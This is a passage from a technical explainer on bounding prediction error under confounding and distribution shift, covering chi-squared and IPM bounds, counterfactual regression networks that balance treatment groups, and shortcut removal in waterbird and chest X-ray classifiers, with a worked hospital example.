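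Irrelevant variables have the opposite effect. Suppose the records also show each patient's ward, all treated patients were in one ward, and the ward has no influence on recovery. With functions between 0 and 1, the IPM is then 1 and the bound rises to 64%, which is worse than the bound without any assumptions. Johansson and colleagues address this by learning a representation of the patients in which the treatment groups look more alike.

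#### The finite-sample theorem

In practice, the hospital has to estimate both the error and the IPM. For squared error and the MMD, Johansson and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the deployment risk is at most the sum of

- the weighted error in the sample
- P(T = 0) × B × the MMD in the sample
- a term for sampling error in the weighted loss, which shrinks as n^(−3/8) apart from logarithms and is larger for uneven weights
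- a term for sampling error in the MMD, which shrinks as n^(−1/2)
- the variance of the outcome among patients with the same records

We can treat the crude rule as a prediction of zero, so its error rate is also its mean squared error. For the simplest class of models, with the Gaussian kernel above and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 77% without weights and more than 100% with correct weights. Both are worse than the 57% that required no assumptions.

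The last term does not shrink with more data. It is 0.17 for the hospital, so even with correct weights and unlimited records the bound would be 47%. Johansson and colleagues say the theorem becomes tight in this case, but that is true only if patients with the same records always have the same outcome.

### Replacing the propensities with a Brier score

The chi-squared bound covers hidden confounders, but it depends on propensities that nobody can calculate if a confounder is missing. Csillag and colleagues therefore replace these propensities with the treatment each patient actually received. If ν(X) is any model's predicted probability of treatment, they show that

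divergence ≤ 2 E[ (w / P(T = 1))² × (ν(X) − T)² ] + 2 E[ (w × T / P(T = 1) − 1)² ]

The first term contains a weighted Brier score, the mean squared error of predicted probabilities. The true propensity given all the confounders has the lowest possible score, so replacing it with any other prediction can only increase the bound. Everything on the right-hand side can be estimated from the records.

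For the hospital's unweighted records, with ν equal to the propensity given severity, the Brier score is 0.09. The bound on the divergence is therefore 8 × 0.09 + 2 = 2.72, while the true value is 0.64. The table gives the bound for other cases where half of the patients receive the treatment.

| Records | True divergence | Brier-score bound |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment by coin toss | 0 | 4 |
| The hospital's records | 0.64 | 2.72 |
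| All severe patients treated, no mild ones | 1 | 2 |
| The hospital's records, correctly weighted | 0 | 18.2 |

In the first three rows, the bound falls as the true divergence rises. The Brier score is higher when treatment is harder to predict, and treatment assigned by coin toss is the hardest to predict, so the best possible data get the worst score. Correct weighting worsens the bound further because the formula squares the large weights on mild patients.

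The limit does not require the Brier score. The treatment a patient received equals the propensity on average, and the average of a square is never below the square of the average. The expectation in the second term, without the factor of 2, is therefore an upper limit on the divergence. This limit is 1 in the first three rows and 4.6 in the last. For unweighted records it always equals P(T = 0) / P(T = 1), which depends only on the share of patients who received the treatment. Jung and Kang prove the same limit directly, though their definition of the divergence includes a factor of one half.

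With worst-case variance, the divergence bound of 2.72 gives a limit of 96% on the crude rule's error. The limit is 130% for the coin-toss trial and 243% for the correctly weighted records. So the Brier-score version cannot be used to show that a randomised trial was randomised, that weighting has removed confounding, or that no hidden confounder remains. It gives a useful limit on the error only if the analyst already knows that the losses vary very little.

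Jung and Kang then turn limits on several divergences into limits on average outcomes. For the crude rule, their limit on the chi-squared divergence gives a maximum error of 62%. Total variation gives 64%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence 70% and the Hellinger distance 85%. None of these maximums can be below 57%, the error under the worst possible set of missing outcomes, because every possible set satisfies their limits.

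The paper presents the method as a way to handle outcomes with no maximum. But the limits it sets allow half of the patients to have outcomes arbitrarily far along the upper tail, so the exact upper bound on the average length of stay would be infinite if stays had no maximum. An estimate from a finite sample would be finite only because the sample has a longest stay.

A different score is more informative about weights. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the bias of weighted estimates of treatment effects and gets a bound that depends on

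E[ ( e(X) / ê(X) − 1 )² ]

where e is the true propensity and ê the estimate. This is a mean squared relative error, so it gives more importance to mistakes about small propensities. In the hospital that treated 99% of severe and 1% of mild patients, estimating the 1% as 2% adds only 0.00005 to the Brier score. The mean squared relative error is 0.125, and the part of the bound for treated patients allows a bias of 12.7 points. The actual bias, from the earlier calculation, is 12.5 points. However, this score requires the true propensity too, so it cannot reveal a hidden confounder.

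The next table compares the bounds for the crude rule, whose true deployment error is 30%.

| Bound | What the analyst must know | Error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| No assumptions | Only the records | 57% |
| Chi-squared, losses between 0 and 1 | True propensities | 54% |
| Chi-squared, known variation in average loss | True propensities and that variation | 30% |
| Chi-squared with Brier score | Only the records | 96% |
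| IPM, functions between 0 and 1 | All confounders | 54% |
| IPM, Gaussian kernel | All confounders and the norm of the loss | 34% |
| IPM, Lipschitz functions | All confounders and the largest difference in loss | 30% |
| IPM with correct weights | All confounders, with overlap | 30% |

### Tests on simulated and real data

Csillag and colleagues tested their bounds on three datasets where they knew both potential outcomes. For the first, they trained generative models on data from IHDP, a randomised trial of support for infants, and drew new patients, treatments and outcomes from the models. The second, ACIC16, came from a 2016 causal inference competition and had no hidden confounders. For the third, they added hidden confounding to ACIC16 by subtracting 20 from the outcome under treatment for everyone who did not receive it.

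The chi-squared bound with the true propensities was almost equal to the true loss on the first and third datasets. On the second, the gap was wider, but the bound and the loss were of the same order of magnitude. The Brier-score version was generally looser but came very close on the data with hidden confounding. Choosing the best λ instead of λ = 1 could make the bounds more than 30 times tighter.

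The results on the third dataset are good largely because of how the team built the confounding. A model trained on treated people cannot learn about the subtracted 20, so its squared error is roughly 400 higher for untreated people. The loss is close to one value for the treated and another for the untreated, and Cauchy–Schwarz is exact when the loss takes a single value in each of two groups. The hidden confounder is also the treatment itself, so the true divergence is as large as it can be. For unweighted records, the Brier-score bound is two to four times this maximum, so its margin is only 1.4 to 2 times too wide. With a weaker hidden confounder, the true divergence would be smaller and the Brier-score bound would be further from it.

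On all three datasets, the IPM bound of Johansson and colleagues, calculated with the Wasserstein distance, was several orders of magnitude looser than the chi-squared bound. This difference does not follow from the mathematics alone, since in the hospital example both approaches give 54% in the worst case and 30% when the analyst knows how the loss varies. The chi-squared bound in the experiments also used true propensities, which a developer would not have.

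In their application to real data, Csillag and colleagues studied the effect of sex on the progression of Parkinson's disease, using features of patients' voices. Hidden confounders were likely, and the recordings predict sex well enough to threaten overlap. They compared models of the difference between a patient's expected scores as a man and as a woman. A T-learner fits a separate model for each sex and subtracts the predictions, while an S-learner fits one model with sex as an input. An X-learner adds a second stage that models the estimated differences. For the T-learner and S-learner, the squared error in the difference is at most twice the sum of the squared errors in the two predictions, so bounding those errors also bounds the error in the effect.

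Random forests in a T-learner or S-learner clearly had the lowest observed losses. With the bounds added, gradient boosting was roughly as good, and both still beat linear models. The X-learners had higher observed losses and wider margins.

These conclusions depend on an assumed variance. The variance of the observed losses was typically between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, and Csillag and colleagues assumed that the variance was below 10⁻⁵ across the whole population, which includes the outcomes nobody observed. If the two sexes were equally common, a variance below 10⁻⁵ would by itself mean that the average observed and unobserved losses differ by less than 0.0063. The assumption therefore nearly settles the question that the bound is supposed to answer. In their simulation, subtracting 20 changed only unobserved outcomes, so it would have raised the true variance without affecting the observed variance.

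### Bounds when the deployment mix is only partly known

A hospital may have recorded the right variables and still not know how common each kind of patient will be in deployment. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, argue that bounds based on divergences are intractable here without strong assumptions about what developers can observe. In their setting, the records cover only part of a population, such as one hospital's patients. Developers know the joint distribution of some of the variables that influenced who was recorded, such as age and income, but only the means and variances of the rest.

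Their bound weights the records by the first set of variables. For the others, it takes the value that makes each combination of inputs and outcome most likely:

deployment risk ≤ E_train[ w(A) × ( max over b of P(X, Y | A, b) / P(X, Y | A) ) × L ]

Here A is the set of variables whose joint distribution is known, b is a possible value of the remaining variables, and all the probabilities in the large bracket come from the training population. Suppose the first hospital knows that severity influenced treatment but doesn't know how many mild cases to expect. The crude rule is wrong only when a patient recovers, which is most likely among mild patients. The bound is therefore 50%, the error the rule would have if every patient were a mild case.

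The method requires the training records to include every variable that influenced selection, so it would not help if severity were missing. To identify them, Liu, Wang and Altman fit a model of selection that reproduces the known means and variances, then keep the variables whose coefficients clearly differ from zero.

They tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, by simulating selection based on factors such as income and insurance. The bound was valid in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the best of four weighting methods. This comparison favours the bound, because the weighting methods estimate the loss itself, and a good estimate should fall below the true loss about half the time. The weighting methods had an average error of about −0.01 in log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome), while the bound was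 too high by 0.06 on average and by 0.17 at the 95th percentile.

The team also applied the bound to records from a single Boston hospital, with All of Us as the target population. For hypertension and diabetes, where the true loss was known, the bound came close to the real increase in loss and did much better than weighting. But in simulations with small samples, the bound could fall below the true loss because some kinds of patient in the target population were missing from the training records.

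## Learning representations in which the treatment groups look alike

Bounds based on distance become looser when the records contain variables, such as the ward, that separate the treatment groups but don't affect recovery. Shalit and colleagues designed a neural network that learns to give such variables less weight. It converts each patient's records x into a list of numbers Φ(x), called a representation, and a penalty during training makes the representations of treated and untreated patients more alike. The method assumes ignorability, so the hospital can use it only if its records include severity.

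### The network and its objective

The first layers of the network compute Φ(x) for every patient, and the network then splits into two branches, or heads. The head h₁ predicts the outcome with treatment, and h₀ predicts it without treatment. An earlier design, the balancing neural network (BNN), had one head that took the treatment as an extra input, but that input could lose its influence when the representation was large.

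Training minimises

average of wᵢ × L(h(Φ(xᵢ), tᵢ), yᵢ) + λ × complexity of h + α × IPM(Φ of untreated, Φ of treated)

where h is the head for the treatment the patient received. The weights wᵢ give the two groups equal total influence. They are not importance weights, and in the hospital they all equal 1. The IPM is either the Wasserstein distance or the MMD, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0, the network is known as TARNet (treatment-agnostic representation network). With a positive α, it is known as CFR (counterfactual regression).

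One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of, say, 100 patients and compute their representations.
2. Pass the treated patients' representations through h₁ and the others through h₀, and compare the predictions with the recorded outcomes.
3. Calculate the distance between the two groups of representations. For the simplest MMD, this is twice the distance between their averages.
4. Adjust each head to reduce its own loss, and adjust the shared layers to reduce the loss plus α times the distance.

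Training on a treated patient's outcome updates h₁ and the shared layers but not h₀. Shrinking every representation would reduce the distance between the treatment groups' representations without making the groups any more alike, so Shalit and colleagues fix the overall scale of Φ.

### The bound and its condition

For squared loss, Shalit and colleagues prove that

mean squared error in the treatment effect ≤ 2 × (treated error + untreated error + B_Φ × IPM_Φ − 2σ²)

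The two errors are each group's error under the treatment it received, IPM_Φ is the distance between the groups' representations, and σ² is a noise variance. B_Φ depends on how sharply the loss changes as the representation changes. If everyone receives the treatment in deployment, the IPM bound on deployment risk has the same form as before, with B_Φ replacing B and IPM_Φ replacing the original distance.

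The proof requires Φ to be invertible, meaning that patients with different records always have different representations. This guarantees that Φ keeps everything in the records that matters for the outcome, though a representation that omits only irrelevant variables would keep it too.

A representation can lower the bound by shrinking a difference between the treatment groups, such as which ward the patients were in. For the crude rule that no treated patient will recover, the bound based on Lipschitz functions was 30%, with a distance of 0.8 between the groups. If the records also include the ward, and the treated and untreated patients' wards count as one unit apart, the distance rises to 1.8 and the bound to 50%. A representation that shrinks the difference between wards to a hundredth of a unit returns the bound to about 30% and is still invertible.

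Shrinking severity instead does not help, because B_Φ grows as the distance falls. If mild and severe cases are a hundredth of a unit apart, the distance due to severity falls from 0.8 to 0.008. But the average loss still differs by 40 points between them, over a hundredth of the original distance, so B_Φ becomes 100 times as large and the product stays the same. Developers generally cannot calculate B_Φ, and Shalit and colleagues treat it as part of α. Shrinking severity therefore lowers the objective as much as shrinking the ward does, apart from any effect on the prediction loss. Fixing the overall scale of Φ does not prevent this, because severity can still shrink relative to other variables.

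### A representation that discards severity

In the extreme case, the network ignores severity, as if the severity column had been deleted. The penalty is then zero, and the bound for the crude rule falls to 14%. But h₁ predicts a 14% recovery rate for everyone, when the true rate is 30%. Since h₀ predicts 41%, the estimated effect of treatment is −27 points instead of +5.

Training can lead the network to drop severity from its representation. On the hospital's records, the mean squared error is 0.167 when severity is used and 0.181 when it is ignored. If the network must either keep severity at full scale or drop it, dropping it raises the prediction loss by 0.0144 and lowers the penalty by 0.8α, so the total loss is lower without severity whenever α is above 0.018. Shalit and colleagues searched values of α from 0.00001 to 1,000, a range that includes this threshold, although the threshold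 depends on the units of the outcome.

Stronger confounding makes the problem worse. If the doctors had treated 99% of severe patients and 1% of mild ones, almost all patients in each treatment group would have the same severity, so severity would contribute little to predictions within a group. Dropping it would increase the prediction loss by only 0.0016, while the reduction in the penalty would rise to 0.98α. The threshold for α would fall to 0.0016. On a held-out set of 400 patients, the increase in loss would be about one standard error, so the developer could easily miss it.

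### The unobservable term in domain adaptation

The same failure occurs in domain adaptation, where a developer has labelled data from one population, the source, and wants to predict in another, the target, whose labels are missing. Johansson and colleagues show that predicting the missing potential outcomes under ignorability is mathematically the same problem. For outcomes under treatment, the treated patients are the source and the untreated patients are the target. Standard bounds in that field have the form

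target error ≤ source error + distance between populations + joint error

The joint error, usually written λ, is the lowest total error that any single model in the class can achieve on the two populations. Nobody can calculate it without target labels, and developers often assume it is small.

Learning a representation can make the joint error large. The joint error is the lowest total error that one model can achieve across the treated and untreated groups. Suppose the recovery rate is 10% at one severity level and 50% at the other, and error is the absolute difference between the predicted and true rates. A model that uses severity can predict both rates correctly, so the joint error is zero. A model that ignores severity has to make one prediction for everyone, which raises the joint error to 40 points. If it predicts 14%, its average error is 7 points for treated patients and 33 points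 for untreated ones. The bound on the error for untreated patients adds the error for treated patients, the difference between the groups' representations, and the joint error, giving 7 + 0 + 40 = 47 points. Without the joint error, the bound would be 7 points, which is below the actual error of 33 points.

Johansson and colleagues avoid this term by requiring the representation to be invertible. For representations that lose information, they mention the alternative of assuming that the lost information matters equally for the observed and unobserved outcomes, but one generally cannot confirm this from the records.

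### Learning weights as well

A later version of the method, often called RCFR, also learns a weight for each patient. Its objective is

average of wᵢ × L(h(Φ(xᵢ), tᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ_h/√n) × complexity of h + α × IPM(weighted groups) + λ_w × ‖w‖/n

The last term discourages uneven weights because they make the estimates less precise. Weights let the network balance the groups without discarding severity. If treated patients get the hospital's importance weights and untreated patients get the reverse, the IPM is zero and h₁ can still predict 10% and 50%.

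Johansson and colleagues prove that, with ignorability, sufficient overlap, an invertible representation Φ and large enough values of α and λ_w, the error of the learned model approaches the lowest error in its class as the sample size n grows. The gap shrinks at a rate of n^(−3/8). A large α is safe in the theorem because an invertible Φ cannot discard information. Without invertibility, the weights may not help. If they are a function of Φ and Φ has already lost severity, every patient in a treatment group has the same weight.

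In practice, few networks meet the condition. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, list 19 methods of this kind. Only two encourage invertibility, and neither enforces it exactly.

### Confounding caused by the representation

The 2023 paper separates two ways in which a representation can fail. It defines them for treatment effects, but the distinction also applies to predictions of recovery under treatment. If the hospital's network drops severity, the best it could do is predict 30% for everyone instead of 10% and 50%, which is a loss of heterogeneity. It actually predicts 14%, and the difference between 14% and 30% is representation-induced confounding bias. Severity becomes a hidden confounder for the network's two heads because the representation omits it, even though it is in the records.

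A representation can safely drop noise and variables that affect only treatment. It can also compress everything else into two numbers per patient, the expected outcomes with and without treatment. It causes bias when it loses confounder information that those two numbers would have preserved.

Melnychuk and colleagues bound this bias by comparing two propensities for each patient, one given all the records and one given only the representation. In the hospital, the first is 0.9 or 0.1 and the second is 0.5, so the odds of treatment differ by a factor of 9. This factor is the sensitivity parameter Λ, the most that a hidden confounder can multiply or divide the odds of treatment. Analysts normally assume a value for Λ, but here they can calculate it because the confounder is in the records.

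With Λ = 9, the correct weights for treated patients must be between 0.56 and 5. Since the weights average 1, at most 100 of the 1,000 treated patients can have a weight of 5. The recovery rate is highest if all 100 of them recovered, which gives (100 × 5 + 40 × 0.56) / 1,000 = 52%. It is lowest if none of them did, which gives 8%. The range from 8% to 52% contains the true 30% and shows that the hospital should not rely on the 14%.

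The hospital could get the exact answer by weighting on severity directly. The bounds are meant for records with many variables, where averaging over everything the representation lost is impractical. They are also conservative, because they widen when the representation drops a variable that affects treatment but not the outcome, even though dropping such a variable causes no bias.

### What the benchmarks show

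Shalit and colleagues tested their networks on IHDP, using records of 747 children, 139 of them treated, with 25 variables and simulated outcomes, and averaged the results over 1,000 simulations. For new children, the root mean squared error in the treatment effect was 0.95 for TARNet, 0.78 for CFR with the MMD and 0.76 for CFR with the Wasserstein distance. The penalty reduced the error by about a fifth. Most of the improvement over older methods came from the two-headed network, since BNN had an error of 2.1 and the best of the others, a method based on regression trees, had an error of 2.3. The penalty made little difference to the error in the average effect, which was 0.28, 0.31 and 0.27 for the three networks.

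On Jobs, a dataset about job training, all three networks had a policy risk of 0.21 for new people. Policy risk measures how bad the outcomes would be if the model decided who received training. Shalit and colleagues could measure it only on participants in a randomised trial, and they suggest the gain was small because the treatment groups in that trial were already alike.

In 2023, Melnychuk and colleagues compared more networks by the share of cases in which the estimated effect would lead to the wrong treatment decision. They used a synthetic dataset with two variables, IHDP, and HC-MNIST, which has images of handwritten digits with simulated treatments and outcomes. The ranges below cover representations of different sizes. The synthetic results are for a representation with two features, the same as the number of variables.

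| Network | IHDP | Synthetic | HC-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet | 2.9–3.3% | 9.8% | 10.9–11.2% |
| TARNet, encouraged to be invertible | 2.5–3.1% | 5.6% | 11.4–12.2% |
| CFR, MMD, α = 0.1 | 1.8–2.2% | 11.9% | 11.1–11.7% |
| CFR, MMD, α = 0.5 | 2.0–2.7% | 17.9% | 12.6–16.0% |
| CFR, Wasserstein, α = 1 | 1.8–1.9% | 10.9% | 24.6–31.2% |
| CFR, Wasserstein, α = 2 | 2.0–2.2% | 13.2% | 30.8–31.8% |
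| RCFR, Wasserstein, α = 1 | 2.0–4.7% | 8.0% | 21.5–30.1% |

Every version of CFR made fewer wrong decisions than TARNet on IHDP but more on the other two datasets. On HC-MNIST, the Wasserstein penalty more than doubled the error rate. Learning weights helped on the synthetic data but did not prevent the increase in errors on HC-MNIST. When the researchers used their bounds to defer uncertain cases, the error rate usually fell. For example, it fell from 24.6% to 14.1% on HC-MNIST for CFR with the Wasserstein distance and the smallest representation. The 14.1% covers only the cases the method did not defer, which are likely to be easier.

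### Why balancing helps on some datasets

Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* that the prediction loss stretches the representation where outcomes vary, while the balancing penalty squeezes it where the treatment groups differ. The two are compatible only if outcomes vary little among the kinds of patients for whom overlap is poor. This condition can hold when the groups differ in a variable such as the ward, which influences treatment but not the outcome, but not when they differ in severity, which strongly affects both.

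The benchmarks are consistent with this. IHDP has very poor overlap for some children, but one of its two potential outcomes is a linear function of the variables, so a model can extrapolate it safely. In HC-MNIST, the features that determine treatment also determine the outcome, so removing the differences between the groups also removes information the heads need to predict the outcome.

The paper's proof supports only part of the explanation. It shows that the penalty favours a representation that shrinks distances, because multiplying all of Φ by a number below 1 always reduces the penalty. But CFR as Shalit and colleagues designed it fixes the scale of Φ, which rules out this rescaling. The proof also doesn't show that the shrinking happens mainly where overlap is poor.

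The 2025 paper proposes keeping the network's representation but correcting the final predictions. Its method fits separate models of the propensity and the outcome using all the recorded variables. For outcomes under treatment, it then applies the doubly robust formula to each patient, with the outcome in place of the loss, and trains a new model to predict the resulting value from Φ(X). If the hospital's representation has lost severity, the corrected model predicts 30% for everyone. This removes the confounding bias but does not recover the difference between mild and severe patients.

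On 77 simulated settings from the 2016 causal inference competition, the correction improved CFR's estimates of treatment effects in 67% to 75% of runs, depending on the version. It also improved TARNet's in 67% to 69%, so most of the gain does not come from undoing the penalty. In a more direct test, which varied α in invertible networks on the synthetic data, balancing increased the error. On IHDP, some values of α did better than the correction. The correction did not improve TARNet on IHDP, probably because some propensities are extreme. The median error in the effect was 0.52 both before and after the doubly robust version.

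*Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023), a paper on treatments that change over time, likewise describes balancing as a heuristic for reducing variance. It states that balancing may increase bias because invertibility is hard to ensure. The three critical papers share several authors, so they are not independent assessments.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

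Ordinary validation loss is a poor way to choose α because it measures error only on outcomes under the treatments patients received. On IHDP, Shalit and colleagues instead matched each patient to their nearest neighbour in the other treatment group and used the neighbour's outcome in place of the missing one. They chose the settings whose predicted effects were closest, in mean squared error, to the differences between the paired outcomes.

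This works in the hospital if similar patients have the same severity. A network that uses severity and predicts an effect of +5 points scores 0.32, while one that drops severity and predicts −27 scores 0.42. But the developer has to measure similarity with the original variables. In a representation without severity, the neighbours would be random members of the other group and the scores would be 0.46 and 0.36, so the developer would choose the worse network. When overlap is poor, the nearest neighbour may also be a very different patient.

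A developer who cares about deployment error can also calculate the weighted or doubly robust error for each value of α, using propensities based on all the recorded variables. If the hospital plans to treat everyone, the weighted squared error is lower for the network that keeps severity (0.170) than for the one that drops it (0.236). However, these estimates are least precise when overlap is poor, which is also when a developer is most likely to want the penalty.

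Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) conclude that developers cannot tune α reliably from observational data alone. Even on IHDP, where the penalty helped, the best α differed between the two potential outcomes and the treatment effect. They advise against balancing unless there is reason to believe that outcomes vary little where overlap is poor.

TARNet, with α = 0, is therefore the sensible starting point. The penalty is worth trying when the dataset is small and many of the recorded variables probably influence treatment but not the outcome. If the developer knows which variables those are, leaving them out is simpler. Otherwise, the developer can raise α in small steps and stop if the held-out loss in either treatment group or the weighted error increases. A smaller distance between the groups doesn't show that the model is better, since the hospital's network reaches a distance of zero by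 discarding the information about who was severely ill.

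## Classifiers and reward models whose labels are tied to an irrelevant attribute

Balancing is risky for the hospital because severity affects recovery, so a representation that omits severity gives wrong predictions. In an image classifier, the variable that separates the groups may be irrelevant to the label, in which case the developer wants the representation to omit it. This setting has no treatment, and a label and an attribute are correlated in training but independent in deployment, like pneumonia and the hospital system in the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues.

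*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) combines weights with a balancing penalty for this case. The method needs the attribute recorded for each training image, but the finished model works without it. One task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where waterbirds usually appear against water.

### The unconfounded population

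Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, and the background matches the bird in 90% of them.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 450 | 50 |
| Landbird | 50 | 450 |

A classifier that uses only the background misclassifies 100 photographs, so its training error is 10%. If bird and background were unrelated, its error would be 50%.

Makar and colleagues call the population without this link the unconfounded distribution, P°. It has the same share of each bird and each background as the training data, but the two are independent. To estimate errors in P°, they give a photograph with label y and attribute v the weight

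u(y, v) = P(y) × P(v) / P(y, v)

The weight is 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56 when bird and background match and 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 when they do not. These are the same importance weights as in the hospital example, because the formula is the same, with bird and background in place of treatment and severity, and the doctors' decisions also matched severity in 90% of cases. The weighted error of the background classifier is 100 × 5 / 1,000 = 50%, which is the correct error under P°.

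Every combination of label and attribute must occur in training, which is the form overlap takes in this setting. Makar and colleagues also assume that the image contains everything needed to separate the bird from the background. They prove that the best classifier in P° then uses only the bird, and that its risk doesn't depend on how strongly bird and background are linked in deployment, as long as the share of each type of bird doesn't change.

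### Why the penalty needs the weights

The training objective is

average of u × loss + α × MMD²(φ on water, φ on land)

where φ is the network's representation of the photograph and the MMD compares the two backgrounds after weighting.

Without weights, a perfect classifier incurs a penalty. Waterbirds make up 90% of the birds on water and only 10% of those on land, so a classifier that labels every bird correctly predicts "waterbird" more often on water. To reduce the penalty to zero, it must label the same share of birds as waterbirds on both backgrounds. If that share is half, it has to mislabel 40 of every 90 waterbirds on water and 40 of every 90 landbirds on land. Its training error is then 40%, the lowest possible with any share, and its error in P° is 22%. With weights, half the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the perfect classifier incurs no penalty.

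The weights alone would be enough with unlimited data and a network that responds to them. The penalty is meant to reduce the number of images needed. For a linear model, Makar and colleagues show that it limits how much the model can use features that differ on average between the two backgrounds, which lowers a standard bound on the effect of sampling error. If the background features vary twice as widely as the rest of the image, a full-strength penalty lowers the bound by the same amount as using five times as many photographs. This compares two upper bounds, so the real saving could be smaller.

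### The learning gap and the structural gap

Makar and colleagues split the difference between deployment risk and weighted training error into two parts:

structural gap = deployment risk − risk in P°

learning gap = risk in P° − weighted training error

The learning gap comes from the finite sample, and the structural gap comes from any link between label and attribute that remains in deployment. The structural gap is zero if deployment matches P°.

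Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of birds on their usual background and 25% of birds on the unusual one. Its error is 7% in training and 15% in P°. If a weighted sample happens to give an error of 13%, the learning gap is two points. If deployment reverses the association, so that 90% of birds appear on the unusual background, the error is 23% and the structural gap is eight points.

The penalty also limits the structural gap. Makar and colleagues prove that if the MMD in P° is at most τ, the gap is below 2τ, given a suitable class of functions and a representation from which the label can be recovered. For the example classifier, τ must be at least 0.20, so the theorem allows an error of up to 55%, while the worst possible error is 25%. The proof supports a tighter result, in which the larger of the two background shares replaces the factor of 2. That share is one half here, so the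 limit is 15% + 0.5 × 20% = 25%.

The condition on the representation matters. A classifier could be right about every bird on water and wrong about every bird on land. It would call half the birds on each background waterbirds, so if the representation were only the classifier's prediction, the MMD in P° would be zero. But its error would rise from 50% in P° to 100% if every photograph had a land background.

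Yi, Wang and colleagues (*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, 2022) avoid the problem by comparing losses among images with the same label. For each label, they take the largest difference in average loss between any two values of the attribute, then average these differences over labels. They prove that, under any association between label and attribute, the risk differs from its training value by at most this number. For the example classifier, the number is 20 percentage points, so the error cannot exceed 7% + 20% = 27%, which is close to the true maximum of 25%. A developer who has recorded the attribute can estimate the number without importance weights, given enough images of the rare combinations. If the attribute is unrecorded, Yi and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the number instead.

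### Waterbirds and chest X-rays

For the waterbird test, Makar and colleagues pasted gulls and warblers onto water and land backgrounds and fine-tuned a network already trained on ordinary photographs. They flipped 1% of the labels of each kind at random and repeated the experiment 20 times. When the background matched the bird in 90% of training images, the method that used both the weights and the penalty did best, especially on test sets where the association between bird and background was very different from that in training. Weighting the penalty produced most of the improvement.

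The penalty also helped when bird and background were unrelated in training, as the theory of sampling error predicts. But the main experiments used backgrounds generated from 500 images chosen because the water or land was easy to see. With the original, noisier backgrounds, no method was clearly better than the others when bird and background were unrelated.

The second test used chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. The task was to distinguish pneumonia from no clinical findings, and the attribute was the patient's sex. The researchers removed X-rays of healthy women until 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Because 30% of all patients had pneumonia, the weights differ from those in the bird test: 7 for women without pneumonia, 3 for men with it, 0.78 for men without it and 0.33 for women with it.

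The table gives the AUC, averaged over five repetitions, when sex and pneumonia were independent in the test set and when they were linked as in training.

| Training method | Independent | Linked as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Penalty within each label, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Neither | 0.62 | 0.71 |

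Adding the penalty to the weights raised the score from 0.69 to 0.75, a gain of about three standard errors. The ordinary network's 0.62 is a less reliable baseline. Ranking patients by sex alone would give an AUC of 0.86 in the linked test set, so an ordinary network that had learned the shortcut well should have scored at least that. It scored 0.71, with a standard error of 0.06, which suggests that its training went badly in some of the repetitions.

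The best method did not remove the shortcut completely. Its model's AUC dropped from 0.85 in one test set to 0.75 in the other. The AUC would have been the same in both if the model's scores did not depend on sex among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Later work on images

More recent studies show that simple corrections can still compete with newer methods. *MIMM-X* (2025) linked the diagnosis of fluid around the lungs to both sex and age in CheXpert images, trained networks to detect the fluid, and measured how well the networks' features could predict each attribute. Accuracy was close to chance with both the paper's own method and plain rebalancing of the data, but above 60% with other methods. The new method's claimed advantage is that it leaves the data distribution unchanged, but like rebalancing, it requires knowing the attributes in advance.

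*SpurCon* (2026) compares methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute that the model handles worst. Its own method, which trains on image features from an existing network, had the highest worst-group accuracy on waterbirds, skin images and CheXpert. The comparison included logistic regression with weights inversely proportional to group size, and deep feature reweighting, which had a slightly higher AUC on waterbirds. When the training data lacked the attribute, *SpurCon* predicted it from a few labelled examples, so errors in those predictions affect the weights.

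A developer may not know which attribute to label. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an automated search for shortcuts, using CheXpert images of collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The researchers split an existing network's representation into 12,288 features, kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without a collapsed lung, and had a language model score how irrelevant each one was. The highest-scoring features supplied attribute labels for a penalty. The language model judges relevance in place of a doctor, and if it is wrong, the penalty could lead the classifier to ignore a real sign of disease.

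Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, try to avoid using attribute labels. Their example is a sentiment classifier that treats the word "Amazon" as a sign of a positive review, then fails when most Amazon reviews are negative. They compare a language model's representation of a text before and after fine-tuning and treat what the two share as stable. Their method did better than other approaches when they planted false associations in text. They acknowledge that the causal prediction can't be calculated from the training data without such structural assumptions, and they don't claim that real language satisfies those assumptions.

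### Which independence to require

The right penalty depends on whether the label influences the input or the input influences the label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model counterfactually invariant if changing only the attribute would never change its prediction. Nobody can observe the same text with a different attribute in ordinary data, so they derive a condition that such a model must satisfy in the records. Writing f(X) for the prediction, Z for the attribute and Y for the label, the conditions are:

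| How the data arose | Condition |
|---|---|
| The label influences the input | f(X) ⫫ Z given Y |
| The input influences the label, and a confounder links label and attribute | f(X) ⫫ Z |
| The input influences the label, and the choice of records links label and attribute | f(X) ⫫ Z given Y |

The last row also requires that the attribute's effect on the input tells nothing more about the label.

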